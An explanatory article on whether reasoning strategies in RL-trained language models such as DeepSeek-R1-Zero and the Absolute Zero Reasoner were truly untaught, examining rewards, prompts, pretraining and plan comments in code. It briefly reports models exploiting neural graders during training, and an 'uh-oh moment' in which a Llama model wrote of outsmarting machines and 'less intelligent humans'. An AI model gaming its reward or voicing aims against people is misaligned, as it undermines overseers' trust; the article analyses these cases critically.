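# Planning, enumeration and trial and error that language models develop without being taught

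## What it means for a strategy not to have been taught

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some models that were trained with scores based almost only on their final answers have begun to solve problems in recognisable ways that nobody showed them. They write a plan before carrying it out, check cases one at a time, or guess inputs to a program and test them until one gives the required output. The best-known report of all three behaviours, from May 2025, describes a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

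Researchers often write that such strategies "emerged", or that the model learned them by itself. The strength of this claim depends on which sources of the strategy the writer is ruling out. A model can pick up a strategy from worked examples, a reward, the wording of the question, or its pretraining text. Ruling out one of these doesn't rule out the others.

### How developers train a model to reason

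Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, cite the textbook definition of a language model as one that assigns probabilities to upcoming words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers take a very large collection of text and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

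A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It is trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so it may follow one exam question with another. If it does work towards an answer, the text it writes along the way is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The trace can help the model reach an answer because the model predicts each new token from all the preceding text, including its own intermediate results.

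Developers have two main ways to make a base model better at solving problems, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set them side by side. Supervised fine-tuning needs a set of triples: a question $x$, a worked reasoning trace $c^*$ and a correct answer $y^*$, with the trace and the answer supplied by human experts or by a stronger model. Training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(c^*, y^* \mid x)],$$

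where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the model assigns. In plain terms, the model learns to reproduce the demonstration, trace and all. A demonstration can be tiny. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek, has one for the question "How much is 5+4?", in which the trace names the task, starts from 5, adds 4 and arrives at 9. If the demonstrations contain plans, the developers have taught planning in the most ordinary sense of the word.

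Outcome-only reinforcement learning does not use $c^*$. Each training example is a question and its correct answer $y^*$. The model can write any trace, and a program compares its final answer $y$ with $y^*$ and returns a reward $r$. Training maximises the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}\,[r(y, y^*)]$. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and call it "zero" training when it starts directly from a base model.

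It may seem odd that a reward for answers could change how a model reasons. The mechanism is fairly blunt. In the algorithm that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of outputs to the same question, and each output gets a score relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If four of sixteen outputs are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct output a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes every token in the correct outputs more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, whether or not the token contributed to the result. If outputs in which the model double-checks its arithmetic are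 correct more often, double-checking becomes more common, even though it was never rewarded directly. A useless habit that happens to appear in correct outputs can spread in the same way.

The formula gives the model nothing to learn from if all sixteen outputs are wrong, because every score then equals the mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a base model that never samples a correct answer cannot improve this way.

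### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The prominent early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek described it in a preprint in January 2025, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September. An outside researcher told *Scientific American* that the model had been "quite influential" in the field (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

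DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people tend to leave out the moments where they stopped and checked when writing up a solution. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared a maths answer with the reference answer or ran submitted code against test cases. To meet the format requirement, the model had to enclose its reasoning in one pair of tags, separate from the answer. The researchers chose not to use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

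Every question came in the same short template. It describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through the reasoning "in the mind" and then gives the answer, and it specifies the tags to use. It does not mention plans, checks or alternative approaches. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer among several attempts. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 90%.

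The responses also got longer, with traces running from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation and describe it as more "thinking time", but the training setup may also explain some of it. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped as a result. Liu and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm, GRPO, also plays a part. As they analyse it, GRPO divides each output's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. Training can therefore lengthen failed attempts without making the model reason any better.

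The content of the traces drew the most attention. The researchers reported reflection, verification and the exploration of alternative approaches, none of which they had asked for. To track this, three experts listed reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "check" and "but", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. This measure is crude because "but" has many uses and longer responses contain more words of every kind. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. These increases happened close to the change in the length limit, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern came from the model and how much from the new setting.

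The researchers highlight what they call an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model was working on the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$. It squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Then it started again from the original equation. In the part of the transcript that the paper prints, the second attempt opens with the same squaring as the first, so the excerpt shows a restart but not whether it brought a new idea. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of DeepSeek's models, describes the behavior more soberly as the model reconsidering text it has already produced, often with a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively".

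DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, the better-known model released alongside R1-Zero, on thousands of example traces before its reinforcement learning, and the company's staff preferred traces that included reflection and verification. Human annotators had rewritten some of R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote others to match. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the vivid reasoning users see in R1 mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", so a trace from that model is not good evidence of untaught reflection.

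### Four things that "not taught" can mean

The narrowest meaning is that the model saw no demonstrations after pretraining. R1-Zero meets this condition and R1 does not.

"Not taught" can also mean that the strategy itself was not rewarded. R1-Zero's reflection meets this condition, but its writing of a trace does not, because the format reward encouraged it. When training R1, DeepSeek also rewarded a feature of the trace regardless of the answer. To stop the model from mixing Chinese and English, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. A developer could reward plans or checks in the same way, so anyone who claims that planning was untaught has to rule this out.

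"Not taught" can also mean that the prompt didn't suggest the strategy. Prompts have large effects on base models. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from another developer, on five sets of maths problems. Its average score was 0.0% with DeepSeek's template, 26.5% with a template containing an instruction to reason step by step, and 38.2% with no template. If a strategy appears under one prompt and disappears under another, it depends partly on the prompt, however the model was trained. R1-Zero's template doesn't suggest reflection, but it does include an explicit instruction to reason before answering.

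In the strictest sense, a strategy was not taught if the pretraining text contained no examples of it, and the claim about R1-Zero fails in this sense. DeepSeek says that it built the pretraining data from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by other models. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the large share of mathematics and code exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". A few earlier studies had doubted that open-source replications of R1-Zero showed a real "aha moment", because their base models used reflective words from the start. Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. They also suspect that Qwen2.5's developers pretrained it on questions joined to their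 answers, since those models answer so readily without a template. If so, even a model labelled a "base model" may already have been trained to answer questions.

A claim that a strategy was not taught can therefore be true of demonstrations and rewards but false of prompts and pretraining. For example, a model might get no worked solutions and earn reward only for correct programs, but be prompted to think before coding and have been pretrained on millions of programs whose comments describe the next step. If it starts to write plans as comments, no one has trained it to do so in the usual sense, but it has hardly invented the practice. Trillions of tokens of human writing very likely contain examples of strategies as common as planning or checking one's work, so almost every claim in this field can only be about what happened after pretraining.

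### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" is also confusing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that the literature uses it both for sudden jumps in accuracy as models or their training data grow and for capacities that no one explicitly trained.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the use of "emergent" that concerns scale, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the models, an objection *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless all ten digits are right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores about 11%, at 90% it scores about 35%, and at 99% it scores about 90%. The score rises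 sharply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent when a finer measure shows it growing smoothly.

The claims about plans, enumeration and trial and error do not depend on the outcome of that argument, because "emergent" in them means "not explicitly trained for". This is close to the definition in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), behaviour "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". A strategy that is emergent in this sense can develop gradually and in a small model. Writers do not always say which meaning they intend. Guo and colleagues use the word on the same page both for abilities that appear once a model is large enough and for reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning produced in a single model. The "aha moment"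 involves another kind of suddenness, a change during training while the model's size stays fixed.

### Plans, search, enumeration and trial and error

The names of the strategies also need fixing, since everyday speech runs them together.

A plan is a statement of steps made before taking them. For example, someone multiplying 48 by 25 might first write "divide 48 by four, then multiply by a hundred", and only then work out 12 and 1,200. If they wrote the same sentence after the calculation, it would be an explanation rather than a plan.

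Search means looking through possibilities for one that meets a condition, as when someone tries to find lost keys. Enumeration and trial and error are both ways of searching.

Enumeration means going through a set of cases or candidates one by one. For example, a person can check whether 97 is prime by dividing it by each prime up to its square root (2, 3, 5 and 7). None divides it evenly, so 97 is prime. Someone who skipped 7 would not have shown that 97 is prime, because the proof depends on checking every candidate.

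Trial and error means proposing a candidate, testing it, and proposing another if it fails. To find the number whose cube is 2,197, one might try 10, which gives 1,000 and is too small, then 15, which gives 3,375 and is too large, and then 13, which is right. Each failure helped to choose the next guess, and there was no list of candidates to finish. Without such a list, a run of failures proves very little, because the next guess may be right.

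Enumeration and trial and error can overlap. Someone who tries every three-digit code on a bicycle lock, from 000 upwards, is both enumerating the codes and testing and rejecting them. When a model's trace looks like this, the label matters less than which set of options the model was working through and whether it covered the whole set.

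## The self-play system in which the three strategies were reported

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without worked solutions, but people still had to collect its questions and reference answers. Zhao and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted to eliminate this work too. They argue that experts can't keep writing good questions as fast as training uses them up, and that a system that has surpassed humans may learn little from human-written questions. Their Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) makes up its own exercises and tries to solve them.

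The system uses self-play, in which one model writes tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Only the prompt differs between the two roles, so a habit the model picks up in one can carry over to the other. A Python interpreter screens the tasks, computes the correct answers and marks the solutions.

### Three tasks from one program

Every task starts as a triplet $(p, i, o)$ of a program $p$, an input $i$, and the output $o = p(i)$. For example, if the program adds up the odd numbers in a list, the input [3, 4, 5] gives the output 8. Hiding different parts of the triplet gives different tasks.

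In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. It can do this by following the code line by line.

In an inversion task, which the paper calls abduction, the solver gets the program and the output 8 and has to find an input that produces it. Both the original list and [1, 7] are correct answers, so the system runs the program on whatever input the solver suggests and accepts it if the result is 8.

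In an induction task, the solver sees half of a set of input and output examples and has to write a program that turns the inputs into the outputs. Infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples, so the proposer adds a short message as a hint. Python tests the solver's program on all the examples, including the hidden half, so a program that just lists the visible answers will fail.

### One training step

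Before training starts, the base model fills a store with valid triplets. The researchers gave the model one example triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, but they say it could have managed without the example.

The model begins each training step by proposing tasks. For deduction and inversion, it sees six triplets from the store, is told to produce something different, and writes a new program with one input. For induction, it sees a program already in the store and writes the message and a set of inputs for the program (ten in the paper's printed example).

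The system then runs each proposal in Python. It drops a task if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses a forbidden module, such as one for random numbers, dates or access to the operating system. It also runs each program twice and drops the task if the outputs differ, because the task then has no single correct answer. Running the program also supplies the correct output, so the model can set a question without knowing the answer. Valid tasks go into the store, where later proposals can draw on them.

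Next, the model solves 64 tasks of each type. If it proposed too few valid tasks, the system adds stored ones to reach 64. Python checks the answers, and a single update then trains the model on both its proposals and its solutions. With 64 proposals and 64 solutions for each of the three task types, a step uses 384 responses. A full run of 500 steps uses about 192,000, not counting extra attempts used only to estimate how hard a task is. R1-Zero's training used far more.

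### Rewards

The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. The model attempts each proposed task eight times, and the system works out the share of successful attempts, $\bar{r}_{\mathrm{solve}}$. The reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r}_{\mathrm{solve}} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r}_{\mathrm{solve}} = 1, \\ 1 - \bar{r}_{\mathrm{solve}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

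If two of the eight attempts succeed, the success rate is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.125 for seven, and zero for none or all eight. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a reward for moderate difficulty, but it is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still occasionally complete.

The exact formula for this reward may not matter much. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, trained AZR with a reward of $1 - 2|\bar{r}_{\mathrm{solve}} - 0.5|$ instead, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Two successes in eight attempts would earn 0.5 rather than 0.75. Final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward.

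The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a response with formatting errors. Proposals face the same penalties, and they count as well formatted only if they pass Python's checks. The rewards don't depend on whether the model wrote a plan, listed cases or made repeated guesses.

AZR's update uses only one response per task, so it can't compare outputs to the same question as GRPO does. Instead, it compares each reward with the average for the same task type and role, which gives six separate baselines:

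$$A = \frac{r - \mu_{\mathrm{task,role}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{task,role}}}.$$

Suppose the solver gets half of the deduction tasks right and a quarter of the inversion tasks, with no formatting errors. The mean deduction reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a correct answer scores +1. For inversion, the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, so a correct answer scores about +1.73. The update therefore reinforces correct answers more strongly on the harder kind of task.

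### Benchmark results

The researchers trained AZR on several models from the Qwen2.5 family and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. "Coder" marks a variant specialised for programming. The researchers tested the models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of maths problems. The combined score is the average of the coding average and the maths average.

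| Starting model | Before AZR | After AZR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Most of the 7B coder model's gain came in maths, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its combined score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier "zero" model of its size, which was trained on 57,000 curated questions. This margin is thin, because two of the maths tests have only 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either adds almost 0.3 points to the combined score.

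The paper puts more emphasis on the gain in maths. It reports that six models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in maths, compared with 15.2 for AZR's 7B coder model. But four of the six started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 that already averaged 37.0 in maths, so they had less to gain. The other two are a fairer comparison because they started from the same coder model as AZR. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still well below AZR's 15.2.

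A gain over a base model can also come partly from learning to answer in the expected form, since the scores of Qwen's base models depend heavily on the template. The instruction-tuned model scored 37.0 in maths, not far below the 39.1 that AZR's 7B coder model reached.

The gains were larger for larger coder models. The 7B and 14B versions started with almost the same combined score, so the starting score can't explain why the 14B model gained more. Llama gained only 3.2 points from AZR, less than the 4.5 from an existing method that uses human maths questions. The benefit of AZR therefore seems to depend a good deal on the base model.

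To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed some of them and retrained the plain 7B model.

| Version of AZR | Coding | Maths | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AZR training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and inversion tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| All tasks, but no earlier examples for the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
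| All tasks, but training only the solver | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Deduction tasks alone gave half of the total gain. Inversion tasks added 0.5 points and induction tasks another 3.0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each type contributes in a "distinct and essential way", but that is a strong conclusion to draw from two ablations. They did not test induction without inversion, and the table gives no range across repeated runs. The ablations also measure only scores, and the paper does not report whether a model trained only on deduction would still use trial and error on an inversion task.

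Training the proposer added only 1.4 points, yet Chae and colleagues call the proposer "the critical component for improvement". Both can be true, because a proposer with no training of its own still supplies new tasks. Training the proposer may matter more in other settings. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar design for mathematical optimisation problems, where the average score over six benchmarks fell from 81.6 to 75.1 without proposer training.

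### What the paper claims about the strategies

Zhao and colleagues write that "step-by-step reasoning, enumeration, and trial-and-error all emerged through AZR training", and that different behaviours stood out on different tasks. They report that the model tries inputs on inversion tasks until one gives the required output, checks its program against each example on induction tasks, and steps through the code on deduction tasks, recording intermediate values. They also report that the model "often" mixes step-by-step plans, written as comments, into its code for induction tasks. They take this as a sign that models may adopt planning naturally because it improves their answers.

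The evidence for these claims consists of selected transcripts and graphs of response length. The researchers write "often" without counting how often each strategy occurs. They also print no transcripts from the same models before training. This is a serious gap because readers can't tell whether the behaviours emerged through training, as the researchers claim, or were already present in the base models. One of the printed transcripts is also a doubtful example. It is meant to show better tracking of a program's state, but the Llama model takes the first four letters of "cookie" to be "code" and reaches the right answer anyway.

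The length graphs, which follow a model through training, show that the 7B model's responses grew longer on all three tasks, and most of all on inversion. Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth on inversion to trial and error. But harder questions can also lead to longer responses. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction questions from different points in training and had the 7B coder model, with and without AZR training, answer each one eight times. The later questions were harder and drew longer responses, especially from the trained model. Harder questions therefore probably explain some of the growth on deduction. The same may be true of inversion, and the paper does not separate longer searches from harder programs. Although inversion responses grew the most, they tended to be shorter than induction responses, according to an appendix.

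### What the prompts ask for

The prompts are the other possible source of these behaviours. They all use R1-Zero's template, which includes a general instruction to reason first, but the instructions for individual tasks go further.

All three proposer prompts include the instruction "First, carefully devise a clear plan" before asking for the code or inputs. The deduction and inversion prompts also call for programs that need "long multi step reasoning" and suggest techniques such as dynamic programming and backtracking. The paper remarks that the model can propose dynamic programming problems, but the model was following a suggestion in the prompt. These two prompts also imply that code will have comments, since their sample programs contain placeholders such as `# your code here` and they ban certain words "even in comments".

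The solver's prompt for inversion tasks contains an instruction to think step by step and then give one possible input, with no mention of guessing, testing or trying again. The induction prompt is much more specific. It has a similar instruction to think step by step, followed by "It may be helpful to work through each input/output pair individually", and an instruction to revise a function that doesn't work "until it does". It has no instruction to plan or write comments, and its sample program has no comments.

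When the model checks its program against the examples one by one, it is doing what the prompt recommends, so this is the weakest of the three cases for an untaught strategy. The cases for trial and error on inversion tasks and plan comments on induction tasks are stronger, because neither strategy appears in the prompt for its task.

Even these two cases may reflect instructions given for other tasks, because one model plays every role. It trains with instructions to revise a failing function in induction tasks and to plan when it writes proposals, and either habit could spread. Comments could also spread through the stored programs that the proposer sees as examples. The researchers stripped comments from the programs that the base model wrote before training, but not from those it added later. Deleting these instructions, repeating the training and counting the strategies again could settle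 the matter, but none of the paper's ablations does this.

The prompts also help to explain the paper's most alarming transcript, which the researchers call the "uh-oh moment". While designing a puzzle during training, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues present this as a possible safety concern. In the proposer prompts, however, the model was told to write difficult problems for an "I.Q. test" of a "test subject", and its reward was highest when the solver usually failed. The wording is still strange, but trying to outsmart whoever attempts the puzzle is close to what the model had been asked to do.

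The three strategies in AZR were "not taught" in only some of the four senses. After pretraining, neither people nor stronger models demonstrated any of them, and no reward depended directly on their use. The prompt suggested checking the examples one by one, but it did not directly suggest trial and error on inversion tasks or comments that set out a plan on induction tasks. The base models had very probably come across such strategies during pretraining.

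### What "zero data" means

This last point is also the main objection to the paper's subtitle, *Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data*. A table in the paper lists "No data" for AZR and between 2,000 and 484,000 examples for competing models. These figures leave out all the text that Qwen2.5 and Llama had already learned from during pretraining.

Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with random internal settings and the rules of each game, so it could not have picked up its strategies from records of human play. AZR also learns through self-play, but it started with a model that could already write working Python.

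The preprint's abstract describes a system that learns "without relying on any external data". In the NeurIPS 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues narrowed this somewhat to "any external human or distillation data" (distillation data are the outputs of a stronger model). Even this is too broad if it includes pretraining, because the pretraining text is external and people wrote much of it. It would be accurate to say that AZR uses no external questions, answers or solutions during reinforcement learning, although people chose the three task types and wrote the prompts and filters.

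In a side experiment, the AZR researchers filled the initial store with programs from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, instead of programs the model had written. Compared with the standard method, coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point, and maths scores were lower. So starting from human exercises brought no lasting benefit, at least with a base model that was already good at programming. Chae and colleagues argue, on theoretical grounds, that AZR can't learn to produce a solution that its base model gives zero probability.

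Other researchers have adopted both the design and the label. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard presents a reproduction she did with two colleagues and includes their code. *LongZero* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long texts, lists several related systems, including versions for games and agents, and R-Zero, in which a challenger and a solver develop together. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and also has "from Zero Data" in its title.

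Of this later work, the study by Chae and colleagues is the most informative about how AZR's behaviour changes. Besides the growth in response length, they found that the model's outputs became less varied during training and that its solutions were less varied than its proposals. This would fit a solver settling on a few reliable methods. They did not examine which methods the solver used, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original reports of planning, enumeration and trial and error.

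## Plans written as comments inside code

Zhao and colleagues noticed that AZR wrote plans as comments in its answers to induction tasks. These comments are easy to see because they are on their own lines in the finished program, but it is harder to tell whether they help the model write it.

### How a comment can affect the code below it

Python ignores comments, which start with a `#`, so they don't change a program's result. But a language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, including the comments it has written, so a comment can change the code the model writes on the next line. A comment can therefore serve as a piece of reasoning trace inside the model's answer without breaking the program.

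Evidence of this effect appeared well before AZR. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) took places in code where programmers had made small mistakes and inserted a comment before the risky line. With the comment, the code models PolyCoder and CodeGen wrote 10–18% fewer of the bugs, and OpenAI's Codex wrote the known fix about 3,000 more times. The researchers supplied the comments, so the result shows that a comment can steer the code after it, but not that models steer themselves this way.

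Only some comments are plans. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list of scores. The comment `# Return the median score` only restates the task. If the model writes `# Sort the scores so the median is in the middle` before the line that sorts them, the comment is a plan, because it picks a step that the task didn't mention. If it writes `# scores are now in order` after that line, the comment is a description.

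It can be hard to tell whether a model's comment guided the code below it. Programmers often write the code first and add a comment above it later, so a model trained on their finished files may put comments above lines simply because that is what code looks like. The network may also have determined the next line internally before it writes the comment. The comment's position shows only that it could have influenced the code. Finding out whether it did requires changing the comment and seeing whether the code changes too.

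Sorting comments automatically is also unreliable. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, had a language model sort comments into seven classes and compared its labels with a person's on 100 snippets. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for comments that explain a design choice but 0.02 for comments that say what a line or block does. Most of the plan comments in AZR's printed example would fall into the latter class.

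### A program with seven numbered steps

AZR's 14B coder model wrote the example program during training, as its answer to an induction task. The program takes a list of numbers and has seven comments, "Step 1" to "Step 7", each followed by the code for that step. The table shows how the program runs on the list [3, 4, 5].

| Step | What the comment announces | Result | Does it affect the output? |
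|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the even numbers | [3, 5] | Yes |
| 2 | Add up the odd numbers | 8 | No |
| 3 | Reverse the odd numbers | [5, 3] | No |
| 4 | Multiply them together | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Add up the digits of the product | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | Add this to each even number in the original list and subtract it from each odd one | [−3, 10, −1] | Yes |
| 7 | Return the new list | [−3, 10, −1] | Yes |

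The code follows the comments, but two steps are useless. The program never uses the sum from step 2, and reversing the numbers in step 3 can't change their product in step 4. The plan also doesn't account for negative products, which make step 5 crash because Python can't turn the minus sign into a digit.

The useless steps are a clue to where the plan came from. The program never uses the sum it computes, and the reversal makes no difference. Since neither step affects the outputs, the model can't have inferred them from the task's examples of inputs and outputs.

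The model may have taken the steps in its comments from the proposer's message, which can contain the whole method. In another induction task in the paper, the solver receives a message with instructions to sort a list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and add up the results. If the message for the seven-step program was similar, the comments may paraphrase it, in which case the model was restating the task rather than planning.

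This is only a possibility, because the paper doesn't include the message for this program. Some messages reveal much less, such as one in the paper that is only an instruction to the solver to work out the rule from the examples. The extra steps could also be a habit from the proposer role, in which the same model has to write programs with many transformations. Or the model may have made the plan in the full reasoning trace it wrote before the program and copied it into the comments, but the paper doesn't include that trace either.

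According to the caption, the model "usually" interleaves comments with code in this way. The paper's other printed induction answer has no comments, even though its message explains the method.

### The comments that AZR's solver reads

Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment on comments, which tested those the solver reads rather than those it writes. In early versions of AZR, proposed programs sometimes contained comments or docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function) that explained what the code did. The researchers deleted all of them to make the tasks harder for the solver. This caused a "significant performance drop", but they don't report the size of the drop, the model or the test. They kept the comments in the final system.

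Their explanation is that the comments had been passing hints from the proposer to the solver. A deduction task already contains the complete program, so a perfect solver wouldn't need comments. But a weak solver may make mistakes tracing a complicated loop, and a comment describing what the loop computes can save it most of that work. If a hint lets the solver sometimes solve a task it would otherwise always fail, training has a correct answer to reinforce.

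This seems plausible, but deleting the comments also changed the example programs that the proposer saw and meant that the model earned rewards for tasks that differed from the ones it had written. Zhao and colleagues suggest this mismatch as a reason for a similar drop when they removed global variables, and it could also explain the drop from removing comments.

Whatever caused the drop, the experiment can't show that a solver benefits from its own comments, because the solver writes programs only on induction tasks and the experiment did not change the comments in those programs.

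The proposer's comments aren't always good hints, either. In one printed proposal for an inversion task, the comments compare two ways of filling a matrix from a jumbled list and choose a "hill-climbing" pattern. The code then fills the matrix in a zigzag. Later comments discuss changing each number depending on whether it is prime or even, but end up leaving every number unchanged. The program uses only the list's length, so any list of the same length gives the same output. These comments look more like thinking than the seven numbered steps do, because they compare options and change course, but a solver that relied on them would misunderstand the program.

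### Comments in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs

Zhao and colleagues compare AZR's plan comments to ReAct, a 2023 prompting method in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions. AZR's solver similarly alternates between comments and code. In ReAct, however, the model can use the result of one action when it writes the next thought. AZR's solver gets no result from Python while it is writing its program, so its comments can't respond to what the code does.

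*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Depending on the prompt, each model either reasons at length before writing the proof or writes it straight away.

The comments appeared in the second mode. On a test set of 244 competition problems, the larger model's proofs averaged 761.8 tokens and the smaller model's 442.6. The researchers found that the larger model "often" inserted short comments that resembled reasoning steps, although the prompt hadn't asked for reasoning. They suggest that large models may reason implicitly in this way without being prompted. They don't count the comments or say how much of the extra length came from them.

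The larger model also proved more of the problems in this mode, 73.8% compared with the smaller model's 68.0%, with 32 attempts per problem. The comments might have helped, but a model almost a hundred times larger would probably do better anyway. When the larger model reasoned before writing the proof, it reached 82.4%, so its comments were at best a partial substitute for a full reasoning trace.

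DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a weaker example of an untaught strategy than AZR. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on worked examples in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, broke a theorem into smaller steps and explained its reasoning. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, they also penalised proofs that left out steps from the model's own plan. This training applied to the mode with a reasoning trace, but both modes share one network, so the habit of explaining steps could easily have spread to the other mode.

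The comments may also serve different purposes in the two systems. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 skips the trace, it can reason in words only in comments. AZR writes a trace before it starts its program, so it may have little left to plan.

### Experiments that change the comments

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct tests of comments in generated code. They used problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks, and gave each model one attempt per problem.

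An initial comparison of 88 models showed no clear link between their commenting habits and their success. Comments made up 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and 71.4% of the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the two models solved 81.0% and 81.5% of the problems. Some models may still need comments, even if others don't.

The researchers then asked three stronger models (Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) to begin each solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining the method. They discarded the code and placed the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer, which the weaker model had to continue. For comparison, the weaker model was also given the same problems and prompt without the comments, so it had to write its own.

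When the comments came from a correct solution, they raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The researchers also shuffled the lines of these comments, used comments from a different problem, and had a language model change one central step so that the method no longer worked. These are the results with comments from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the problems that it had solved:

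| Weaker model | No comments supplied | Correct | Correct but shuffled | One step made wrong | From another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 70.8 | 67.4 | 48.2 | 19.6 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9 | 58.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 26.3 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4 | 52.3 | 45.4 | 28.4 | 8.5 |

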